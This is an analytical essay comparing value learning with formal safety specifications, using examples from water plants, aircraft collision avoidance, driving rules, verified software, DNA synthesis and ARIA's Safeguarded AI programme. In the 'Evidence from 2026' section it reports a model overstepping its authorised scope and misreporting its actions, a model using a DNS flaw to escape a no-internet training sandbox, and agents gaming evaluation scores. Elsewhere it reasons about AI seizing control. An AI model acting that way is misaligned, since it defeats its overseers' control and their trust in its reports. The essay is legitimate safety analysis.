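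A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second line, absurd as it sounds, because that line only adds two minus signs to the first. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanations people find reasonable, such as "she wants clean water but sometimes forgets to check", are probably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which it can't learn from observation alone.

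This is less damaging than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, and developers could try to build them in. People can also say what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to ask for coffee at 8 every morning than to make it yourself for several days while an AI watches. But words and ratings still leave some ambiguity. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), more than one reward function will generally explain the same feedback.

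Some ambiguity remains even if we know exactly how the operator makes decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that her behaviour then determines her reward function only "up to a state-dependent potential". This means that one can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when she leaves, and her best choice stays the same. For example, suppose she can open valve A or valve B, which fill different reservoirs, and then has to drain whichever one she filled:

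| Action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open valve A | 1 | 1 |
| Open valve B | 0 | 10 |
| Drain the reservoir that A fills | 0 | 0 |
| Drain the reservoir that B fills | 0 | −10 |

Both reward functions give opening A a total of 1 and opening B a total of 0, so the operator opens A under either one. If engineers then change the pipes so that B fills the same reservoir as A, the true totals stay at 1 and 0, but B is now worth 10 under the learned reward. An AI that maximises the learned reward would switch to B, even though its choices had matched the operator's perfectly until then.

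Real people are harder to learn from because nobody knows exactly how they make decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that most methods assume people choose roughly optimally, with some noise, and that data from real people visibly differ from this assumption. They think it will never be realistic to eliminate such ambiguity and errors, "except possibly in very narrow domains". Narrow domains may therefore make values easier to learn as well as specifications easier to write, so success with a specification for a chlorine pump is only weak evidence that writing specifications is easier than aligning values.

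### Why a learned reward is hard to read

Anyone reading the table above would ask why valve B earns 10, but a developer who trained a neural network to score outcomes would have no such table. The network could contain billions of numbers, none of which would have to correspond to a valve. She could test the network on many examples, but every complete plan in the old pipes would get the right total.

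Interpretability researchers try to find readable concepts inside such networks. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard faculty member, suggests that the concepts are inherently messy, so a description of a network can be readable or extremely reliable but probably not both. Suppose a one-page summary of a reward model is right about 99% of plans. If an AI searches through 100,000 plans, the summary is wrong about roughly 1,000 of them, and the AI could easily pick one of those. A summary that was right about 99.999% of plans would be wrong about roughly one, but it might be too long to read.

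According to the essay, interpretability is useful for diagnosis but unnecessary for alignment, since people already control companies and complex software without fully understanding them. That is a fair point, though people control companies partly by writing rules that the companies have to follow.

### Whether language models made values easy to specify

The complexity of human values used to be one of the main arguments against writing them into an AI. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this problem much easier. He was responding to Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, and he distinguished two tasks:

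1. Produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. Get an AI to care about maximising that function.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But by 2023, people could ask the language model GPT-4 whether an outcome they described was good, and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett thought models would soon be adequate for the first task. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the second task was solved. In his view, the complexity of values mostly shows that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can code them by hand.

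Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting something as complex as human values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions did little to achieve that. Barnett felt that the reply missed his point. A model could know what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, he argued, but GPT-4 gave people answers that they could read and use.

Part of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgements you get by asking people, while some of his critics seemed to mean what people would want after idealised reflection. A language model could be good at the first and bad at the second. The judgements people give when asked are probably enough to stop an AI from poisoning a reservoir. They are also the fairer comparison with a safety specification, which doesn't encode idealised reflection either.

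Another participant objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be built into the AI and use everything the AI knows. That answer seems right, but it doesn't address a different objection, that the model's judgements are still a proxy for what is good. If developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, a plan that only looks good to people can get the same score as a plan that is good.

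A shorter description of human values isn't enough to make an AI likely to adopt them, because as its understanding of the world improves, it takes less information to specify any concept within it, including the wrong ones. Suppose a better model shortens the description of "what people value" from 1,010 bits to 20, and the description of "what people approve of" from 1,000 bits to 10. If each extra bit halves the chance that training selects a goal, training favours approval by about 1,000 to 1 both before and after. Nobody has measured such lengths, so the real odds could be far better or worse.

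Barnett's argument seems right about the first task, at least for ordinary cases. It weakens the claim that writing specifications is easier because human values are too long to write down, since developers can now avoid writing down most of those values. But we can infer little from it about new kinds of plans that a powerful AI might find.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Suppose you ask an AI whether a water plant should report a failed bacteria test, and it correctly says yes. This is evidence that the AI knows what people want, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it were running the plant and reporting the failure would stop it from finishing its task.

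People disagree about how strongly an AI's good behaviour shows that it has good values. Barnett thinks GPT-4 may have only predicted human morality without caring about it, or even lied about its motives, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalised well. People normally treat consistent behaviour as evidence about someone's motives, and it would be odd to ignore it completely for an AI. But a system that wanted approval would also behave well wherever people were likely to check, so good behaviour in those situations can't distinguish it from a system that cares about morality. Barnett acknowledges that GPT-4 doesn't immediately show that AI systems smarter than humans will be easy to align.

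### Safe motivations that don't match human values

In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Joe Carlsmith argues that an aligned AI doesn't need to share human values exactly, which would make alignment much easier. He accepts that an extremely powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would probably create a world that is worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to resist shutdown or go rogue in other ways. The motivations that matter most for this are aversions to certain actions, and these can be strange by human standards as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI meets.

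A small calculation shows why this target is easier to hit. Suppose the best permitted option is worth 8 to an AI, successfully seizing control is worth 10, a failed attempt is worth 0, and an attempt succeeds 90% of the time. An attempt is then worth 9 on average, which is more than 8, so the AI would try. If the AI also has an aversion to seizing control that subtracts more than 1, it won't. An aversion of 2 or 20 would be enough, even if it came from a very inhuman motive. But if the AI valued control at 1,000, the aversion would have to be more than 892. This is why Carlsmith wants to avoid giving AI systems long-term goals of their own where possible.

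He lists several remaining problems. An AI that dislikes some rogue actions could find another one that its aversions don't cover, which is the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem again. An AI might behave well only to get through training. Its aversions also have to work the first time it has a real chance to seize power, and whether they will is harder to predict if they are alien to us. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange drives, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

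*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* proposes a related target, an AI that precisely follows its specification where the text is clear and otherwise interprets it as a jury of ordinary people would. The AI should appeal to higher values only to fill gaps. This would prevent it from deciding that a benevolent dictatorship is best for everyone, but also from disobeying a disastrous order on moral grounds, a drawback the essay accepts. The essay also says that nobody yet knows how to make compliance robust enough.

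Under these proposals, an AI would not have to learn everything that people value, so it is unfair to compare learning all of it with writing a short list of forbidden outcomes. The more relevant question is whether it is easier to write a sufficient list of limits or to train an AI that reliably respects the limits people intend.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that it is still hard to train models to respect limits reliably. The company had planned to release Astra in October but shelved it, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, and it didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. It showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,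 said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be connected to the regression. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

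The case shows that a newer, more capable model can be worse than its predecessor at respecting what users permit. Astra probably understood the word "permission", though the press reports don't describe a test of that. The case doesn't show that Astra had bad values, since a habit of persisting too long could produce the same behaviour. The reports don't include failure rates, so we can't tell how far short of the required standard the model fell. OpenAI found the problem before release, which is somewhat encouraging.

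External limits failed in the same month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access. On 20 September it used a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The specification "no internet access" was short and clear, but the system meant to enforce it had a flaw.

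Results from Anthropic are more encouraging about aligning learned values. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time, trying to improve the models' scores on three to five tests.

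The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

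For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents needed several tests, because methods they developed against only one didn't generalise. They also didn't always remove a failure completely. In two runs on flattery, which served as comparisons for versions with parts removed, they closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

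After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had also beaten the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven failures where human ideas were available. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that fixing known failures may not require much data, even in a large model.

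However, somebody had already described each of these failures and built a way to measure it. The agents were solving ten partly specified problems, and no test would have covered a failure that nobody had thought of. So the study is better evidence that developers can train away listed faults than that a model has absorbed human values in general. Chen and colleagues also say that their tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The second limitation matters because developers use such training to make agents more capable and persistent.

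The automated researchers also had alignment problems. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise training data that imitated the tests. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, though an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

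### Letting a neural network define the hard words

Developers don't have to choose between writing everything down and learning everything. They can write a formal specification and let neural networks supply the meaning of the concepts that are hardest to define, which is level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. At the water plant, the specification could be

$$P\big(f(x_i) = 1 \text{ for some resident } i\big) \le 0.001,$$

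where $x_i$ describes resident $i$'s health over the coming week according to the world model, and $f$ is a network trained to output 1 if someone falls ill.

This keeps several benefits of a specification. Residents can read that the specification covers everyone, lasts a week and allows a one-in-a-thousand risk, and they can object to any of these terms. The verifier still checks the AI's plan before it takes effect, so the AI doesn't have to care whether anyone falls ill. Engineers can freeze $f$, test it separately and replace it without retraining the AI that runs the plant.

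But the verifier only proves something about what the network outputs. The risk that people care about satisfies

$$P(\text{someone falls ill}) \le P(f \text{ flags someone}) + P(\text{someone falls ill and } f \text{ flags nobody}).$$

The specification limits the first term on the right. Engineers have to estimate the second by testing the network on known cases, but those tests may not apply to the plan the AI chooses. If the network learned from hospital records, it might miss an illness caused by a chemical that no water plant has used, and an AI searching for cheap plans could choose that chemical.

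Learning from examples is ambiguous here too. In hospital records, "is ill" and "went to a doctor" nearly always go together, so a network could learn either one. If a plan made residents less likely to see a doctor, for instance by wrongly telling them that their symptoms are harmless, a network that had learned "went to a doctor" would score the plan as an improvement in public health.

Engineers can limit the damage from the network's mistakes by keeping the chlorine range and adding the learned predicate as a second condition. Those mistakes then can't let through a plan that the range alone would have blocked. But the network could still block good plans through false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one healthy resident in 1,000, it would flag about ten people in a town of 10,000, so practically no plan would pass. The engineers would have to allow plans with some flagged residents, a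 few of whom might really be ill.

Doctors can examine residents afterwards and find out how often the network was wrong about illness. It would be much harder to check a network that detects whether someone has been "manipulated". A language model could probably classify many ordinary cases well, as Barnett's argument suggests, and that might be enough for a system that only sends fixed messages. But for an AI that can say anything, a verifier would be relying on a learned judgement about the kind of influence that people find hardest to recognise.

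## Specifications for narrow, well-modelled domains

Many people who doubt that anyone can specify safety in general still expect specifications to work for pumps, aircraft and computer programs. This narrower claim needs to be stated exactly, or "narrow domain" could just mean any domain where a specification happened to work. One version is that in a well-modelled domain, people can write a specification that prevents nearly all the serious harm a system could do there, with less work than training an AI whose values they could trust with the same job.

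### What makes a domain well-modelled

Suppose a verifier has approved a controller for one week. Someone could still come to harm in three ways. The controller could break the specification even though the world model is right ($V$). The world could do something that the model excludes ($M$), and nothing might then bring the system to safety ($F$). Or the controller could keep to the specification and harm someone anyway ($G$). So

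$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(V) + P(M)\,P(F \mid M) + P(G).$$

A verifier only bounds $P(V)$. Suppose it proves a bound of 0.1%, the model fails in one week out of 100, and the rescue then fails one time in 20. The first two terms then add up to at most 0.15%. No calculation inside the model gives $P(G)$, the risk from the specification gap.

For the total to be small, a domain needs roughly these properties:

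- **Few relevant variables.** If each variable has ten levels, five variables have 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Twenty variables have $10^{20}$.
- **Dynamics that people can bound.** If errors double every hour, a forecast that starts 0.1% wrong is about 100% wrong after ten hours. Chlorine decays, so errors about how much the plant added shrink along the pipe.
- **Agreement on what counts as failure.** Otherwise $P(G)$ depends on whom one asks.
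- **A safe fallback**, such as a simple controller or a state in which the system can wait.
- **A monitor that notices in time when the model no longer fits.** The time it takes to detect the problem plus the time the fallback needs must be less than the time until harm occurs.

A system can easily meet the last condition on paper and still fail it in practice. OpenAI needed over two hours to stop the training run in which its model had reached a public chatbot. That would be fast enough for most problems at a water plant but far too slow to keep two aircraft from colliding.

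Ammann's description of suitable domains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is close to this list. She wants a solid scientific understanding and no dominant chaotic dynamics. She excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable as a group. For example, if 10,000 residents decided independently when to run a tap, their total demand would be fairly steady. The model would also have to allow for events that make people act together, such as half-time in a televised football final, when thousands may go to the toilet at once.

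Ammann's list of suitable uses includes electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She also argues that a model can leave out most of the physics. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this contact well enough. But Ammann notes that nobody certified how large the approximation's error could be. The robot is therefore good evidence that simple models can be useful, but weaker evidence that people can put a bound on the models' errors.

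### Aircraft: a network that passes and still collides

The ACAS Xu system helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and both speeds.

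Guy Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) checks ten properties of these networks. One property requires a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another says that a network must not report "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The paper proves the latter property for all 42 networks tested, and finds a network that violates a different property.

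The property about an intruder straight ahead sounds like collision avoidance, but its numbers show otherwise. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. Even from 1,800 feet, they would meet in about 0.93 seconds. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees per second, so in that time it would move the aircraft only

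$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 980 \times 0.052 \times 0.93^2 \approx 22 \text{ feet}$$

to the side. Engineers usually count anything within 500 feet horizontally as a near collision, if the aircraft are also at similar heights. So a network could satisfy the property perfectly while the aircraft collided. What matters is the advice it gave half a minute earlier, and how each piece of advice changed the situation in which it gave the next.

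Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks had this limitation, covering single answers ("open-loop" properties) when avoiding collisions depends on the whole sequence of advice and movement ("closed-loop"). Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, calculating which situations could have come just before each one, then which could have come before those. To make this manageable, they rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that it gave one answer per cell. Whenever the method failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding.

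They found these collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that only flew straight. The result applies to an early prototype of the compressed networks, so it doesn't show that the original table or any aircraft in service is unsafe.

The case supports the intermediate claim in one respect, since "The aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" fits on one line and hardly anyone would dispute it. Researchers instead checked ten less relevant properties, mainly because those were easier to prove. The hard part was proving the property that mattered, and the danger was that proofs of the others would reassure people.

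Even the better property is incomplete. A system that told every aircraft to turn all the time might avoid collisions but make flying useless, so the designers of ACAS Xu also had to decide how many unnecessary turns to accept for each collision avoided. But they could decide this without a general theory of what people value.

### Road vehicles: what the car in front might do

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

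$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

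Suppose both cars are driving at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). Let the response time be 1 second, the acceleration 2 metres per second squared, and the two braking rates 4 and 8. Then

$$d_{\min} = 25 + 1 + \frac{27^2}{8} - \frac{25^2}{16} \approx 78 \text{ metres}.$$

A more permissive regulator might assume a response time of half a second, since computers react quickly, and require the rear car to brake at 6:

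| | Cautious values | Permissive values |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration before responding | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Rear car's minimum braking | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's maximum braking | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Minimum distance | 78 m | 30 m |
| Cars per lane per hour (5 m long) | about 1,080 | about 2,570 |

The formula is the same in both columns, and a verifier could prove that a car obeys either version. But the cautious values would cut the capacity of a busy road by more than half. The permissive values require harder braking, which could injure passengers or cause a collision with a human-driven car behind.

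Physics limits the possible values but doesn't determine which one to use. Some cars can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. If the front car braked at 10 and the rear car kept to the cautious distance, the rear car could hit it at about 28 kilometres per hour in the worst case. A regulator could assume 10 for every car, but everyone would then have to keep an extra 8 metres away because of a few sports cars. Deciding which behaviour is reasonable to expect from other drivers is a social choice, like setting the acceptable level of chlorine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulation to set the values.

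RSS also contains a judgement about blame. No driving rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with others on every side can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS is instead meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. That seems a sensible definition of failure, but it relies on right-of-way rules, which differ between countries and which people sometimes break for good reasons.

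Specifying a safe following distance still looks easier than having an AI learn one from drivers. At this speed, a driver who stays one second behind the next car leaves 25 metres, less than the minimum in either column. An AI that learned from many such drivers would learn to tailgate, whereas engineers can include in the specification the worst case that drivers neglect. The advantage is smaller at a crowded junction, where a car has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

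### Software: what attackers couldn't reach

The strongest evidence for narrow specifications comes from software, where engineers built the environment they have to model. In a chip that works correctly, the next state follows exactly from the current one. Specifications and unverified code can still contain bugs, but engineers don't have to estimate physical quantities such as decay rates.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, describes the work. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The teams used the verified kernel seL4 to separate the programs on the helicopter's mission computer, wrote important parts in languages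 that rule out common memory errors, and checked that the components could communicate only as the design allowed. They did not prove that the helicopter would fly safely.

A professional red team then attacked the vehicles. Attackers could take over the quadcopter before the rebuild. Afterwards, the red team had six weeks and full access to the source code, and found no way in. On the helicopter, DARPA let the attackers start inside the partition that ran the camera, as if they had already broken into it. They could disrupt the camera's software but couldn't get from there to the flight controls. Ammann notes that the verified components also held up in tests on the helicopter with people on board.

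This is much better evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for mistakes in the assumptions as well as in the code. But it came from a few vehicles and one team of attackers with limited time. The properties were also favourable, since nearly everyone agrees on what "the camera can't send commands to the flight controls" means, and that property is worth having whatever the helicopter is for.

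HACMS protected a machine from outsiders, but containing a powerful AI often requires protecting everyone else from what the AI does, which can be far harder to specify. Engineers can prove that a program never overwrites its own memory by describing only the program and the computer it runs on. To prove that the program's ordinary-looking messages never trigger an unknown bug in some server elsewhere on the internet, they would need a model of every server it might contact. Cutting the program off from the internet keeps the specification short but rules out many of the uses people want.

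### DNA synthesis: three things one might prove

Laboratories use machines that build DNA to order, and a malicious person or AI could use one to make a dangerous virus. Proponents and critics of formal guarantees disagree about whether a proof could prevent this, partly because they have different specifications in mind.

The most ambitious specification for a DNA synthesis machine is that it builds nothing that would harm people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's view that "we should not expect provably-safe DNA synthesis machines" and summarizes his reason, which is that predicting how dangerous a virus is would take a molecular simulation of an entire body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA is safe for humans would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't even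 know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The critics seem clearly right about this specification.

Ammann proposes to prove something narrower: that a virus can't get into human cells, which it must do to infect someone. She would model every pairing of a protein encoded by the virus's genes with a protein on the surface of human cells, each in a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no viral protein can help the virus enter, it can't infect anyone, so the proof doesn't require predicting how often a patient would cough. The test would also block some gene therapies, which use viruses to get into cells.

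Blocking therapies may be a bigger cost than it first appears. A coronavirus makes about 30 proteins, and by one estimate human cells have about 2,900 kinds on their surfaces, which gives 87,000 pairs. Suppose the test has to be cautious and wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, with errors independent of each other. The chance that a completely harmless virus passes is then

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{87{,}000} \approx 0.02\%.$$

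To let through about nine in ten harmless viruses, the model would have to raise false alarms on only about one in a million pairs, so it has to be extremely precise as well as cautious.

"Cannot enter a human cell" is also a proxy for "cannot harm people". It would permit a virus that destroyed wheat, or DNA that made bacteria produce a poison. Engineers could add tests for crops and toxins, but they would have to think of each danger first.

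Ammann sketches a plan that goes beyond blocking. Researchers would tag fragments that might help a virus enter cells, find antibodies against them, and refuse to synthesise only those for which no antibody works. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for the tagged sequences in the environment. This would save many useful therapies, but safety would depend on hospitals, manufacturing and early detection rather than on a proof about a protein. Ammann says this is too hard for current capabilities, and her account describes a research goal more than a working example.

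Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark wrote the paper that Hatfield-Dodds was criticising. Omohundro replied that they had assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and hadn't proposed to determine automatically which DNA is safe. The machine would have to reject any sequence that wasn't on the list, and engineers would have to ensure that nobody could bypass the check.

This specification needs almost no biology, so Dickson's doubts about modelling the body don't apply to it. A verifier is well suited to comparing an order with a list, although protecting the physical machine from tampering is harder. But biologists constantly order sequences that nobody has made before, and each one would have to wait for the board. The board would also need to consider combinations, because someone can assemble a genome of 30,000 letters from 150 pieces of 200 letters, and every piece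 might look harmless on its own.

The dispute is only partly about mathematics, because the easier a specification is to prove, the more people have to judge for themselves what is dangerous. A list may be an excellent solution for a few hundred routine products, but for research on new medicines it mostly moves the difficult work to a committee.

### Why ARIA moved towards software

ARIA has budgeted £59 million for Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme's decisions are some evidence of where people who believe in specifications expect them to be useful soonest.

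The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, an AI system that could use them, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. For the second part, ARIA intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. Up to five teams had 3.5 months to prepare full proposals. ARIA stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

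ARIA moved the money into the tools. It then dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. In May 2026, Ammann published the new thesis, which attributes the changes to AI progressing faster than expected and to timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified checks becoming less likely. Ammann's programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices.

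The change doesn't show whether specifications work for physical systems. ARIA didn't say they had failed, and Dalrymple said that the conviction behind the programme was unchanged. Ammann's thesis still lists energy dispatch, medical devices and even water and wastewater operations among possible applications. But ARIA cancelled the call that was supposed to produce larger demonstrations.

Some of the reasons bear on the intermediate claim. ARIA wanted results sooner, and Dalrymple noted that feedback is much faster in information technology than elsewhere. Engineers can attack a firewall thousands of times in a day and repair it, but testing a new controller on a power grid takes longer and risks a blackout. Under the call Ammann's programme now runs, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. The teams must also state which threats and assumptions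 each proof covers. So people can find out quickly and with little risk that a software specification was wrong, an advantage that the five conditions leave out.

The programme's other explanation is more troubling for the original proposal. ARIA had hoped to show that people could get much of the benefit of powerful AI through narrow, verified applications, which would be far less risky than letting anyone talk to it directly. According to Ammann's programme, progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A verifier at the water plant can stop the plant's own AI from poisoning the town, but if somebody else runs an AI without a verifier, the town is safe from it only if the plant's computers can also withstand an attack from outside.

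This explains why Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. The specification is now meant to protect possible targets from all AIs, rather than to contain a particular one.

It is still unknown whether this will work at the necessary scale. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA's side, calls it an open question whether AI-assisted proofs can secure industry-grade software quickly enough to matter. HACMS showed what specialists could prove about the software of a few vehicles, but the work of proof has historically grown faster than the size of the system.

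### Whether many narrow guarantees add up

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that each application is narrow but argues that the method for producing such applications is general. If people could quickly make a world model and a specification for one domain after another, they might cover much of what matters. Verified hardware and software would leave attackers fewer ways in. Secure grids, water supplies and transport would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do, and give people more time to deal with harder problems.

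How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone is looking for the gaps. Suppose an attacker could cause a disaster through any of 100 computer systems in a city, and that each unverified system has an independent 30% chance of containing a usable flaw, while verified systems have none.

| Systems verified | Chance that at least one usable flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically 100% |
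| 80 | 99.9% |
| 95 | 83% |
| 99 | 30% |
| 100 | 0% |

Verifying 80 of the 100 systems would remove about 80% of the risk from accidents but almost none of the risk from an attacker who can try every system. Against that attacker, most of the benefit would come from verifying the last few. This calculation is too pessimistic where some systems matter more than others, since engineers can start with the most dangerous ones, and even a persistent attacker may run out of time. But it suggests that partial coverage helps least against the powerful adversaries Ammann worries about most.

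Omohundro uses the same fact to argue for proofs. He expects powerful AI to find and exploit every weakness, so he thinks any complex system without a proof is probably unsafe. That could well be true of software, and it would make formal methods necessary but not sufficient.

Two systems can also have guarantees that are each correct but don't keep people safe when the systems are connected. Suppose engineers prove that a water plant never delivers unsafe water as long as it never loses power for more than 30 minutes. Another team proves that the electricity grid remains stable as long as it may disconnect any customer for up to two hours. Both proofs could be correct, but the grid could still disconnect the plant for long enough to stop it chlorinating the town's water. Somebody has to check the assumptions behind one guarantee against what the other guarantee allows. Ammann's programme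 is developing mathematics for combining models in this way, which should catch such a conflict if both assumptions are written down. However, the number of possible connections grows quickly, since a hundred systems have 4,950 pairs.

Dickson objects that narrow guarantees miss the most serious risks. He argues that if people can't expect guarantees for DNA machines, drones or chatbots that might misinform them, they should be even more sceptical about guarantees against humans losing control of AI. His conclusion may be right, but the inference is weaker than it looks, because some ways of losing control involve computers that engineers can model well. Proving that a program can't leave the machine it runs on is probably easier than proving that a virus is harmless, even though the consequences of failure could be worse.

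The inference is more convincing where an AI can do damage without breaking anything. If a company gives an AI access to its bank account and staff, the AI can do damage with the permissions it already has, and it can persuade people to give it more. Ammann doesn't expect formal guarantees to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. So even verifying every power station and operating system would leave out persuasion, bad advice and much of what happens inside companies and governments.

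Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Wherever it doesn't, people will keep using the learned system, and someone will still have to deal with the risks. He does support using AI to develop verified software, and he has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests whether programs keep to stated properties.

He also thinks that building AI systems that only answer questions is an unstable plan. Anyone could turn such a system into an agent by adding one loop of code that prompts it for the next action, carries out the answer, and repeats. The spread of language-model agents since then makes his point look strong.

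Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network of any kind can look for a solution as long as it also supplies a proof for a simple gatekeeper program to check. This also avoids Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the networks are far too large to verify. Omohundro thinks an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, without having goals of its own.

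That answer works well when people can state the problem formally. An engineer who asks for a pump schedule or a faster sorting program loses little by insisting on a proof. But a manager who wants an AI to "improve customer service" has no formal problem to give it. She would have to write one first, while her competitor could give the same request to an unverified agent right away. So the competitive disadvantage of requiring proofs is probably small in well-modelled domains and large outside them, where much of the money is.

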